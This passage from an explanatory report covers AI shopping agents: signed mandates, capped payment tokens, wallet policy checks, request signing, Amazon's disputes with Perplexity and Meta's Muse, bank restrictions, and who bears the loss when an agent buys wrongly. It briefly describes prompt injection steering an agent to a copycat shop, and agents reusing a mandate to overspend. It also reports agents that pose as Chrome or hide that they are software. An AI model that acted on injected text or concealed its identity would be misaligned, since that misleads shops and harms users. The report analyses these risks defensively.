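Mastercard relies more on a signed record. In March 2026 it announced Verifiable Intent, a standard it developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as a way to know that an agent did exactly what the user asked and nothing more. It covers purchases with and without the user present, and Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay, according to PPC Land. Google and Mastercard have since given Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance too.

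These designs may converge. EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, is working on a common way for shops, issuers and networks to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do. They do not routinely share this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Without it, an issuer may know that an agent made a purchase but not whether the consumer's instructions allowed it.

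Following the network's rules protects a developer from the network's fines, but users can still bring claims if they believe the agent exceeded its authority. The law of agency and payments determines whether it did.

### The payment token from OpenAI and Stripe

OpenAI and Stripe built a narrower control into their Agentic Commerce Protocol. They released the protocol in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. When a user decided to buy, OpenAI sent the payment details to a payment processor with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returned a token, which OpenAI passed to the shop to charge. Stripe calls its version of this token a Shared Payment Token.

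OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* makes the token single-use and leaves refunds and disputed charges to the shop and its processor. For the runner's shoes, a token with a $112 maximum could not be used for a $140 charge or a second pair. But limits on amount and time would not stop the shop from charging $112 for the wrong shoes. Under AP2, the shop is supposed to check for that mistake before it takes the money.

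OpenAI later moved away from Instant Checkout towards shops' own apps and product discovery, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026). The delegated token was designed for Instant Checkout, whereas ChatGPT Wallet gets its tokens from the card networks. It is unclear how widely shops still use the delegated token's protocol. The idea of a single-use, capped token remains in use, as Link supplies Muse with single-use cards on the same principle.

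### AESP's eight checks

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a stricter control for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. The software that holds the signing key compares each payment with a policy set by the user, running eight checks in a fixed order. The table gives the limits Wang chose for a planned test, with all amounts in units of one asset.

| Check | Limit in the planned test |
|---|---|
| 1. Amount of the payment | At most 100 |
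| 2. Time of day | 09:00 to 21:00 |
| 3. Recipient | One of 10 permitted addresses |
| 4. Blockchain | One of 3 |
| 5. Method | One of 4 |
| 6. First payment | Needs human review |
| 7. Balance left afterwards | At least 10 |
| 8. Budget | 500 a day, 2,000 a week, 5,000 a month |

If a payment passes all eight checks, the software signs it. Otherwise the request goes to the user's phone and expires after 30 minutes by default. The user needs a fingerprint or similar authentication to raise a budget, while smaller changes, such as adding a recipient, need only a confirmation.

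A user can have several policies, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. This is convenient, but users can easily misjudge what they have allowed. If the runner once allowed $300 for a birthday present at the same shop and never withdrew the permission, the agent could buy a $250 pair of shoes despite the later $120 limit.

Wang's main hypothesis is that the gate automatically blocks at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones. If an agent makes 20 legitimate purchases a month, 5% would mean about one interruption for the user instead of 20 approvals. Wang also hypothesises that the protocol adds less than 200 milliseconds to a typical transaction.

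The test would use 1,500 artificial requests, 1,000 of them attacks and 500 legitimate. It would compare AESP with a wallet with no checks, one that checks only the amount, one that checks the amount and the time, and one that runs all eight checks but drops failed requests without asking anyone. Wang would also remove one check at a time to measure how much each contributes.

Wang has not reported any results. The software goes through 208 tests of its individual functions, but these do not measure how many attacks the gate would stop.

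Good results would also mean less than the 90% target suggests, because the test would mostly measure whether the code follows its rules. The harder question is whether a user's rules separate good purchases from bad ones. About 950 of the 1,000 attacks are designed to break at least one of the policy's rules, so software that applies the rules correctly should catch about 95% of all the attacks. Software could miss 50 of those 950 and still reach the target. The 500 legitimate requests are designed to comply with the policy, which makes the 5% target easier to meet too, although Wang expects the first-payment rule to cause some false alarms.

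In the other 50 or so attacks, each payment passes every check, but together the payments might use up a whole day's budget within minutes. Wang expects the system to escalate many of these, yet the algorithm approves any request that passes all eight checks. The word "block" raises a similar problem, because the full system sends failed requests to the user instead of rejecting them. Only the version that drops failed requests would block 95% of attacks on its own. With the full system, the result would depend on whether the user rejected the requests or let them expire, and Wang acknowledges that an attacker could send dozens of requests to wear the user down.

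The guarantee also depends on the agent having no other way to reach the signing key, an assumption Wang states. Similarly, in ordinary shopping, a wallet's spending limit doesn't apply to purchases made with a card already saved with a shop.

None of the eight checks concerns the goods. AESP has a separate contract for the buyer's and seller's agents to sign, which includes the item and, unlike AP2's standard fields, a delivery deadline. The runner could therefore hold the seller to delivery by Friday. But the gate compares only the contract's price and currency with the user's policy, so it would not detect if the agent had agreed to delivery on Monday.

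### What a valid signature proves

A valid mandate proves that the holder of the signing key approved certain conditions and that nobody has changed them since. In AP2, the agent's signature also proves that the agent named in the mandate placed the order, and the checks confirm that the order met the conditions. A shop or issuer can rely on this without trusting the agent.

The purchase may still not be what the user meant. Mastercard itself warns that credentials can be valid "but still misaligned with intent". The alert on Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a flight within every limit the traveller set, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller must clear customs and check in their bags again. The traveller never asked for enough time to make the connection, because any human travel agent would have known to allow it.

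AP2 makes a vague request more precise by turning it into product numbers, but the agent chooses which numbers go in the draft mandate. If it includes a trail shoe by mistake and the runner signs without noticing, the signature is valid and every later check will pass, because the error is in the mandate itself. AP2's conditions are optional, so the runner could leave out the goods field, but the agent could then buy anything the three shops sell for up to $120.

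A mandate can list acceptable alternatives, such as the same shoe in red or blue. But AP2's standard goods condition requires every item on the shopping list, so one unavailable item with no listed alternative stops the whole order. This is a problem for long orders such as groceries. If each of 40 products has a 98% chance of being in stock, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are available is about 45%. Listing one equally available alternative for each product would raise it to about 98%, but the user would then have to review 80 products, which few people would do carefully.

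AP2 lets a user permit repeated purchases, with a set frequency, a maximum number and a total budget. Suppose a runner allows 12 monthly orders of energy gels at $40 each, with a total budget of $500. If the price is $45 from the first order, 11 orders still go through, for $495, and the twelfth fails. A separate limit of $42 per order would block the first one. These fields control how often the agent may use the permission. They do not directly stop a shop from signing the runner up for a subscription and then charging a saved card, though a single-use token would block the later charges.

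**Prompt injection.** Limits are most valuable when hidden text has influenced the agent, because they hold even if the agent's judgement fails. An attacker might steer the runner's agent to a worse offer, but the wallet would still refuse to pay an unlisted shop or spend more than $120. The protection is weaker if the attacker reaches the agent before the runner signs. The agent could then add a copycat shop to the draft, and the runner would catch it only by reading carefully. The shop's web address is often the easiest way to tell a copy from the real shop, but AP2 makes it optional.

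Another risk is that an agent could reuse a mandate. An AP2 agent must not use the same mandate for a second purchase unless the first attempt has failed. Wallets and networks may enforce this rule, but they do not have to. If the agent's own safeguard failed and nobody else refused the extra purchases, the agent could buy the runner a pair from each of the three shops, spending up to $360 on a $120 permission.

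The Mondaq alert advises developers to state how much discretion the agent has over details the user never mentioned, and to let users narrow or withdraw permission before the next purchase. Both would help, but a long list of conditions would make the agent much less convenient. It may be better to check firm limits in code and ask the user about the few remaining choices that are expensive to reverse.

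### OpenAI's plan for standing limits

OpenAI plans spending limits by amount, category and period for ChatGPT Wallet, along with further safeguards based on biometric checks and records of what users authorised, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

OpenAI's June 2026 agreement with Visa would also let users set spending caps, restrict which shops an agent could use and decide when it needed approval, while Visa handled fraud detection and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

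Amounts and periods are easy to enforce. A limit of $150 a month caps the loss at $150 in any month, although a user who never checked could lose $1,800 in a year. Categories are harder to enforce, and AP2 has no standard field for them. Card networks classify shops by line of business, which can't separate running shoes from televisions at a department store that sells both. Even a perfect "running shoes" category would include the trail shoes. OpenAI's three limits would therefore be better at limiting the loss from a bad purchase than at preventing one, unless users could also name shops or products.

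Visa expects people to move to spending limits gradually. Its executive Jack Forestell told Fortune (2026) that most users would at first approve each purchase, and that after a thousand approvals the agent might ask whether they wanted it to stop checking. A long record of approvals is a reasonable basis for trusting an agent to buy the usual groceries from the usual shop, provided the user was reading the requests. It is much weaker evidence about a shop the agent has never used, so the new permission should cover only the kinds of purchases the user has already been approving.

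Businesses may find it easier to set narrow limits because they often plan their spending. Mastercard describes a coffee shop owner who asks an agent to build the shop's website. The agent chooses providers for photography, writing, a domain name and hosting, then presents a single plan with an estimated budget. The owner could approve that plan once and still know which companies would be paid and roughly how much.

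## Identifying the agent to shops and banks, and their right to refuse it

A mandate is useless if the shop blocks the agent before checkout. Shops have good reasons to block automated visitors, because hostile bots test stolen card numbers, try out leaked passwords and buy up scarce stock. A legitimate shopping agent can look much like one of these bots because it also clicks quickly through product pages. Shops therefore need a way to identify shopping agents, whether they want to accept them or refuse them.

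### Browser names and other clues

When a browser or bot requests a web page, it sends a short label, called a user-agent string, that names the software. *Web Bot Auth*, from specification.website, points out that anyone can copy the name of a well-known bot, so a thief's software can use the name ChatGPT. An agent can also use the name Chrome, which makes it look like a human visitor.

Sites use the same names in robots.txt, a public file specifying which pages bots may read. Amazon's file names 99 agents and bars them from the whole site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. But the file works only on bots that have a published name and choose to obey the file's rules. Meta publishes no name for Muse, so Amazon could not list it.

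A site can also check the network address a request comes from. Panero's *OpenAI Use Case*, a short presentation to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, calls lists of these addresses brittle because they change often. Many sites also look at behaviour, such as how fast a visitor clicks, but this is guesswork, and a wrong guess can shut out a paying customer.

A site may have little evidence that a visitor is an AI agent. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that most of the agents it studied did not disclose by default that they were AI. Meta's engineers wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", and the agent uses a real, current browser, so a shop's records show an ordinary customer session. Amazon nevertheless identified Muse's sessions in September 2026 and has not explained how.

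### A signed request, step by step

A more reliable method is for the agent's developer to sign each request. HTTP Message Signatures, a web standard also known as RFC 9421, sets out how to sign a request, and Web Bot Auth applies it to bots and agents. OpenAI signs the requests of its cloud browser in this way, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains the procedure to website owners. If the runner's agent opens a page at one of the three shops, it works like this:

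1. OpenAI has already created a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which can only check them, in a directory on chatgpt.com.
2. OpenAI's software takes certain parts of the request, signs them with the private key and attaches three lines of information. One gives the address of the directory, another lists what the signature covers, and the last is the signature itself.
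3. The shop's firewall, or the delivery network that carries its web traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone else's key made the signature or if anyone has altered a signed part.
4. The shop applies its own policy to the agent it has now recognised. It can let the agent in, refuse it or limit what it may do.

The programmer Simon Willison recorded one of ChatGPT's signed requests in August 2025. The table explains the fields that Willison found.

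| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | The address of the website | Stops anyone from reusing the signature at another site |
| `@method`, `@path` | The type of request and the page | Stops anyone from reusing it for another page |
| `signature-agent` | chatgpt.com | Names the site that publishes the key |
| `keyid`, `alg` | The key and the signing method | Tells the shop how to check the signature |
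| `created`, `expires` | Two times, one hour apart | Limits how long a stolen copy would work |
| `nonce` | A random value | Lets the shop spot a second use, if it keeps a record |
| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | States what the signature is for |

The user-agent string in the same request listed the browser as Chrome, so a site that read only the browser name would have mistaken ChatGPT for a person. Checking the signature would have shown that it was an agent.

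The signed fields include the page address but not the body of the request, where an order form normally puts the shoe size and delivery option. Encryption protects those details on the way to the shop, so a stranger can't easily change them. But if the runner and the shop later disagreed about which delivery option the agent had chosen, this kind of signature would not settle the dispute.

Most shops won't need to write any software to use the system. OpenAI's instructions cover Cloudflare and Akamai, two large delivery networks, and the bot-detection company HUMAN. All three check the signatures automatically, so the shop only has to choose a setting. Sites hosted by Vercel need no change. Web Bot Auth is unfinished. In August 2026, *Verify an AI Agent* described it as three drafts that the IETF had not yet combined into one adopted document, although Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI were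 already using it.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key for chatgpt.com sent the request, but not that the sender is honest. A fraudster could register a web address, publish a key there and send requests with valid signatures. The shop therefore needs a list of developers it trusts, and the card networks' agent registries can serve as one. Mastercard tells shops that they can look up a signed agent there and that they should keep running their own fraud checks.

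A shop may know from the signature that OpenAI's software sent the order, but the signature doesn't identify the user. Nothing in the fields Willison recorded distinguishes the runner from any other ChatGPT customer. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* labels the agent's access "intermediary", which means that end users can control what it does, whereas the operator itself controls a "direct" bot.

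Even if a register tied each agent to a legal person, the shop would learn only whom to contact, not who is legally responsible. The signature also does not show what the runner permitted, which the mandate is meant to show.

The main weakness of signing is that some developers have an incentive to avoid it. A signature helps a shop to admit an agent, but it also makes the agent easy to refuse, so a developer that expects a refusal does better by keeping its agent anonymous. The operator of a hostile bot has no reason to sign either. An unsigned visitor could therefore be a person, a thief or an agent whose developer does not want to ask permission. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began when Perplexity declined to identify its agent.

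### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, which the courts call the Assistant. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Only the user's own browser exchanges data with Amazon.

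Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Comet Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in a federal court in California in November 2025. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' private accounts through an agent that could log in and place orders. Amazon also alleged that Perplexity had agreed to an earlier pause and that Comet later passed itself off as Chrome, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

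Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and on a similar Californian statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a CFAA claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

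Perplexity answered that an agent works like a human assistant, who needs only the customer's permission to order something from Amazon. Amazon argued that the customer can't give that permission alone, because the account is on Amazon's computers.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a temporary injunction against Perplexity, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later, Law360 reports, so the ban never took effect.

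At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker said that Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August the court lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They treated the Assistant, however advanced, as a tool and the user as the person who accessed Amazon, since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. They added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for choosing an AI browser. The claim under Californian law failed for much the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes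 Judge Milan Smith as writing that an injunction would also "impair consumer choice".

Perplexity won because the court treated the Assistant as a tool rather than as a human assistant. A human assistant who logs in to Amazon is a person, and so could be the "whoever" in the statute. The court would then have had to ask whether Amazon's permission was necessary, which is the question Perplexity lost on in March. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, had argued that the Assistant is a tool operated by users, not by Perplexity.

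The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, quotes the judges' statement that they were not creating a new legal regime for such agents. They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or whether different facts could show that Perplexity itself had entered Amazon's servers. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

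The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September to rehear the appeal before a larger panel, and no judge asked for a vote. Amazon then filed an amended complaint. Amazon now says that evidence from Perplexity's servers contradicts what the company told the appeal judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

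*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead. Amazon still has to prove those claims. If the mobile version did send requests from Perplexity's servers, the main reason for the August ruling would not apply to it.

### Agents that run in the cloud

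The same gap matters for the most popular agents. Comet runs on the user's computer, but Muse and OpenAI's dots run in the cloud, so the shop is contacted by a machine the user does not own. Meta describes Muse's machine as a dedicated computer that the user and the agent share. After the August ruling, a court could still decide that the user is the one visiting the shop, or that Meta is.

A shop's terms of service are a more dependable ground for refusal, but they bind the customer who accepted them, not necessarily the developer. Amazon could close the runner's account, but it would have little reason to sue over one pair of shoes. Developers that have accepted a site's terms themselves face more legal risk. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, won its CFAA appeal, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ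 agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages.

Users could also face claims if the law treats them as the ones accessing the site. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's commentary, raises this possibility and sees no easy answer. If courts strictly enforce every website's terms, people could become liable without realising it, but if courts ignore the terms, shops lose a means of keeping out visitors they have clearly refused.

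### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon invoked its terms to block Meta's Muse agent on 20 September 2026, twelve days after the agent's launch. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had accepted. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

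*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports Amazon's three reasons for the block: Meta had not told Amazon that Muse would use the store, Muse does not identify itself, and it appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta's own description supports the claim that Muse does not identify itself. The password claim is harder to assess. Meta says that each user's passwords stay inside that user's virtual machine and that the model works only with stand-ins for them. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of this design and no published evidence from Amazon that the design is unsafe.

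Amazon also compared Muse with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says normally need a business to opt in before they sell its products. Applying that rule to agents would give airlines and hotels, as well as shops, the right to be left out unless they agreed to take part. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites, identifies itself but includes brands unless they opt out.

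### JPMorgan and the warning to customers

Banks have more to lose than shops, because an agent with a customer's password can move the whole balance. On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent in. He said there could be thousands of "rogue agents".

JPMorgan already had such a policy. It does not allow third parties to obtain customers' passwords and log in for them, according to a spokeswoman cited in Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. An outside agent can read some account data but cannot send money or pay a bill. The bank supports customer-authorised data sharing through open banking providers, which doesn't involve handing over a password.

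Dimon also warned about liability. According to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026), he said that people who use these agents "should understand the risk" and that customers who hand over access are making their own decision. He later told an audience in Chicago that an agent needs the customer's bank code to make payments and may not act properly once inside. His remarks imply that a customer who shares a password may have to answer for what the agent does with it. Whether the bank can refuse a refund on that ground depends on payment law.

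The ban applies to agents that log in to the bank, which is narrower than some headlines suggest. A card payment with a network token needs no bank password, so the policy, as JPMorgan has described it, would not stop a customer's agent from buying the running shoes that way.

### Security or self-protection

Both companies also have commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. An agent that compares every shop could send the customer elsewhere. Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, much of which depends on people looking at its pages. Perplexity argued that Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements, and told the appeal court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools. Amazon launched one such tool, Alexa for Shopping, in May 2026.

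There is a strong security case against agents that hide that they are software or collect passwords. A shop can't properly investigate a suspicious order if it doesn't know that software placed it, and stored passwords are an obvious target for thieves. Shops also have to deal with agents' mistakes. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained in 2026 that shopping agents often got prices and other data wrong, although he said Amazon was talking to their developers about improvements.

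But security explains only part of Amazon's policy. Its robots.txt file bars GoogleAgent-Shopping, an agent with a published name, from the entire site, so an agent would not get in just by identifying itself. If security were the only concern, Amazon could set conditions for entry, such as signed requests and single-use cards, and admit any developer that met them. The charge that Amazon is protecting itself is therefore plausible, though a shop may have both motives, and wanting to keep its customers does not by itself make a refusal unlawful.

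JPMorgan's position is easier to defend on security grounds. It opposed password sharing by financial apps long before AI agents appeared, and it doesn't exempt an agent because it is popular. But its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, also linked agents to the existing competition for deposits, according to NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*. An agent with permission to pay could move idle savings to whichever bank offered the best rate. With read-only access, the agent can find that rate, but the customer has to make the transfer.

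A limited mandate would meet much of the security objection without a complete ban. Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the financial software company Embat, told ABC Money that businesses have long let others act on their bank accounts within set limits, with two people approving payments and a record of who authorised what. Embat has an interest in wider access, but the practice he describes is a real precedent. Dimon said JPMorgan was building its own tools. If the bank eventually lets its own agent make payments but refuses outside agents that are equally restricted, the security argument will be much harder to defend.

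### What OpenAI asks of shops

OpenAI has chosen to cooperate with businesses and published a Commerce Partner Playbook alongside ChatGPT Wallet. The playbook asks them to claim their listing in ChatGPT and upload product feeds with current prices and stock, according to The Paypers. Accurate feeds would reduce the pricing mistakes Jassy complained about. They would also make ChatGPT a better place to start shopping, which would benefit OpenAI as much as the shops.

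The Playbook then asks shops to set their firewalls or content delivery networks to recognise Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's separate instructions for HUMAN's customers encourage them to let verified traffic reach sign-in and checkout, where a shop has the most reason to be careful. A cautious shop could let the agent browse and fill a basket but keep it out of shoppers' accounts until it had seen how the agent behaved.

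Even after an agent gets past the firewall, a fraud system that checks only the payment may not recognise it, because the signature is attached to the web request. The Playbook therefore asks shops to work with their payment and risk providers on recognising agent purchases. OpenAI is doing the same with the fraud-prevention companies Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, and the payment providers Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe.

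Shops can also build plugins that let an agent check stock or manage a basket, or add WebMCP tools, which offer such functions directly on the website. Agents then have to guess less than when they click through pages built for people. Both options cost money to build and maintain, and Help Net Security expects merchants to do most of the adjusting. Because so few sales come from agents, a small shoe shop could reasonably start with the firewall setting and leave the rest until more of its customers use agents.

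## When an agent's purchase binds the user and who bears the loss

A user may object to a purchase after the shop has accepted the agent's order and charged the card. Contract law decides whether the user owes the shop the price, and payment law decides whether the bank has to return the money. The results can differ, so a bank may have to refund a charge even though the shop still has a claim to the price, and a shop may take back goods even though the bank would not have had to refund the charge.

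### Whether the order binds the user

American law has had rules on contracts made by software for more than 25 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. The Act does not define when an action is attributable.

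UETA gives more guidance. Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if the order was that person's act, and the official comments treat a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. On this view, the runner has bought whatever the agent ordered. Under the comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from how people program and use the machine. This reasoning fits Amazon's automatic buying well, because the customer has chosen both the product and the price. It is harder to apply to open delegation, because the runner neither programmed the agent nor chose the shoes. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously and left courts to adapt the rules.

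Courts could also borrow from the law on human representatives. A human assistant binds the customer by acting within actual authority (what the customer told the assistant to do) or apparent authority (what the customer led the shop to believe the assistant was allowed to do). If the runner set a limit of $120 and the agent pays $140, the agent has no actual authority for the purchase. But the shop saw a genuine account and a working card, so apparent authority may still bind the runner.

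A mandate can change this result, because a shop that has seen a limit can't claim it didn't know about it. AP2 helps the runner more if the agent buys the wrong shoes than if it spends too much. The shop receives the mandate that names the road shoe, so it would have a weak case for keeping the money if it sold the agent trail shoes. The spending limit is in the other mandate, which the shop usually doesn't see, so it can honestly say it knew of no limit.

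UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law body, addressed unexpected purchases in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it. But the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this. The rule would protect a user whose agent ordered something absurd, but it applies only in countries that adopt it.

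### Mistakes by the user and by the agent

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's program. For example, a shopper might type 11 pairs of shoes instead of one on a website that offers no chance to correct the error. To undo the order, the shopper must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the shoes and not have benefited from them. But if the shopper's own AI agent orders 11 pairs, section 10 probably doesn't help, because the shopper didn't make the error.

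The runner would then depend on the ordinary law of mistake. American courts are reluctant to release a buyer when only the buyer was mistaken, unless the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop might have reason to question an order for 40 pairs of trail shoes in the same size, sent to a private address, but it has no reason to question an order for one pair.

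In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered an alleged mistake in trades between two programs. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trader's program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake by others, and ruled for the trader. This test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is much harder to apply to an AI agent, whose developer doesn't decide in advance what it will buy or at what price.

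Consumers in the EU and the UK often have a simpler remedy, because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. It therefore rarely matters whether the user or the agent chose the wrong shoes. The right does not cover goods made to order or bookings for a particular date, such as concert tickets. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping, so the runner there would have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

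### Debit cards, credit cards and borrowed authority

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what American consumers can lose to unauthorised debit card payments and other electronic transfers from their accounts. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* gives the usual caps as up to $500 for debit cards and $50 for credit cards, although a debit customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

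A debit payment is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. But if the consumer gave that person the card or login details, the payment counts as authorised, even if it exceeded the consumer's instructions, unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person was no longer authorised.

Regulation E's exception was meant for situations such as lending a card to a relative, and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under it. The answer may not matter much to a user who wants a refund. If the agent is only a tool, the user started the payment, so the tool argument that helped Perplexity against Amazon would hurt the user's claim. If the developer counts as the person who received the card, the exception applies. A fake shopping agent is different, because the regulation protects consumers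 from people who obtain their card details by fraud.

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. It treats a charge as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which may also include an agent that exceeded its instructions. But consumers can separately dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, including goods that arrived late. If the shop promised the runner's agent delivery by Friday and the shoes came on Monday, the runner could dispute the charge.

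| What went wrong | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders trail shoes for $119 | Authorised, so the bank owes no refund | Authorised; a dispute is weak because the shop sent what the agent ordered |
| The agent pays $140 for the right shoes despite a $120 limit | Probably authorised, because the runner gave the agent the card | Authorised if the agent had apparent authority |
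| The agent pays a copycat shop $90 and nothing arrives | Probably authorised; later charges by the fraudster are not | Probably authorised, but the runner can dispute the failure to deliver |

The cards differ most in the last row. Both regulations treat the payment to the copycat shop in much the same way, but only Regulation Z gives the runner a separate right when goods never arrive. In the first two rows, keeping the shoes also weakens any claim by the runner that the charge was unauthorised, because under both regulations a charge counts as unauthorised only if the consumer received no benefit from it.

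The card networks' own rules narrow the gap. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, notes that the networks voluntarily offer zero liability for unauthorised charges and extra rights to reverse payments. A debit customer can therefore often recover money from a shop that never delivers. But these protections depend on the payment method, which an agent may choose. The white paper warns that agents looking for lower prices may use new systems, including stablecoins, that offer consumers less protection.

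Sources disagree about how far the law already answers these questions. Mondaq's alert on agent payments says that the law on disputes between users and their banks is largely settled, and that a user who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows unless the user has told the bank that the permission has ended or the bank has broken its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association finds it uncertain how the law applies. The wording of Regulation E favours the alert's view, at least for an agent the user knowingly gave a card.

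Some banks are also using their customer agreements to shift the risk to users. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, an update from the law firm Hunton, describes a new Chase online banking agreement, effective 1 January 2027, under which customers who give an AI agent access authorise everything it does. Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November 2026, treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon warned customers about this transfer of risk in October.

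The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits such clauses because it doesn't let a bank remove a consumer's rights by contract. A clause can make it clearer that the customer authorised an agent they invited, but it can't make a thief's transfer authorised. The case is harder when a prompt injection has taken over the customer's own agent. The bank would argue that the customer gave the agent access, and the customer would argue that the fraudster was by then making the payment.

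### Why the shop often pays

The issuer usually pays for the runner's refund first, but under network rules it can pass the loss to the shop's bank and then to the shop, unless the shop can prove that the customer authorised the payment. That is hard to prove if the customer never visited the site. *The Next AI Frontier* predicts that shops without an accepted form of proof will block agents' payments with their existing fraud controls.

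Shops also face customers who simply regret a purchase. The Mondaq alert warns that a customer who dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to report a problem with delivery or acceptance instead. The issuer must investigate, but if it credits the customer, the shop normally bears the loss. A shop with too many reversed payments may also face penalties or lose its payment processor. Large shops can use contracts to pass some of this risk to the companies that run the agents, but a small shoe shop probably can't.

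An article on Mondaq about loss allocation calls many of these purchases "misauthorized", meaning that the user gave a genuine agent some authority and the shop had good reason to trust the order, but the result was not what the user intended. In *Who Said 'Buy'?*, Wagner and Mushahwar describe an agent that is told to find the best deal and buys running shoes the user would never have chosen. They expect such disputes to depend on whether anyone can prove what the user allowed. The user, the shop, the payment firm and the developer each hold only part of the evidence.

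### Business payments in the United States

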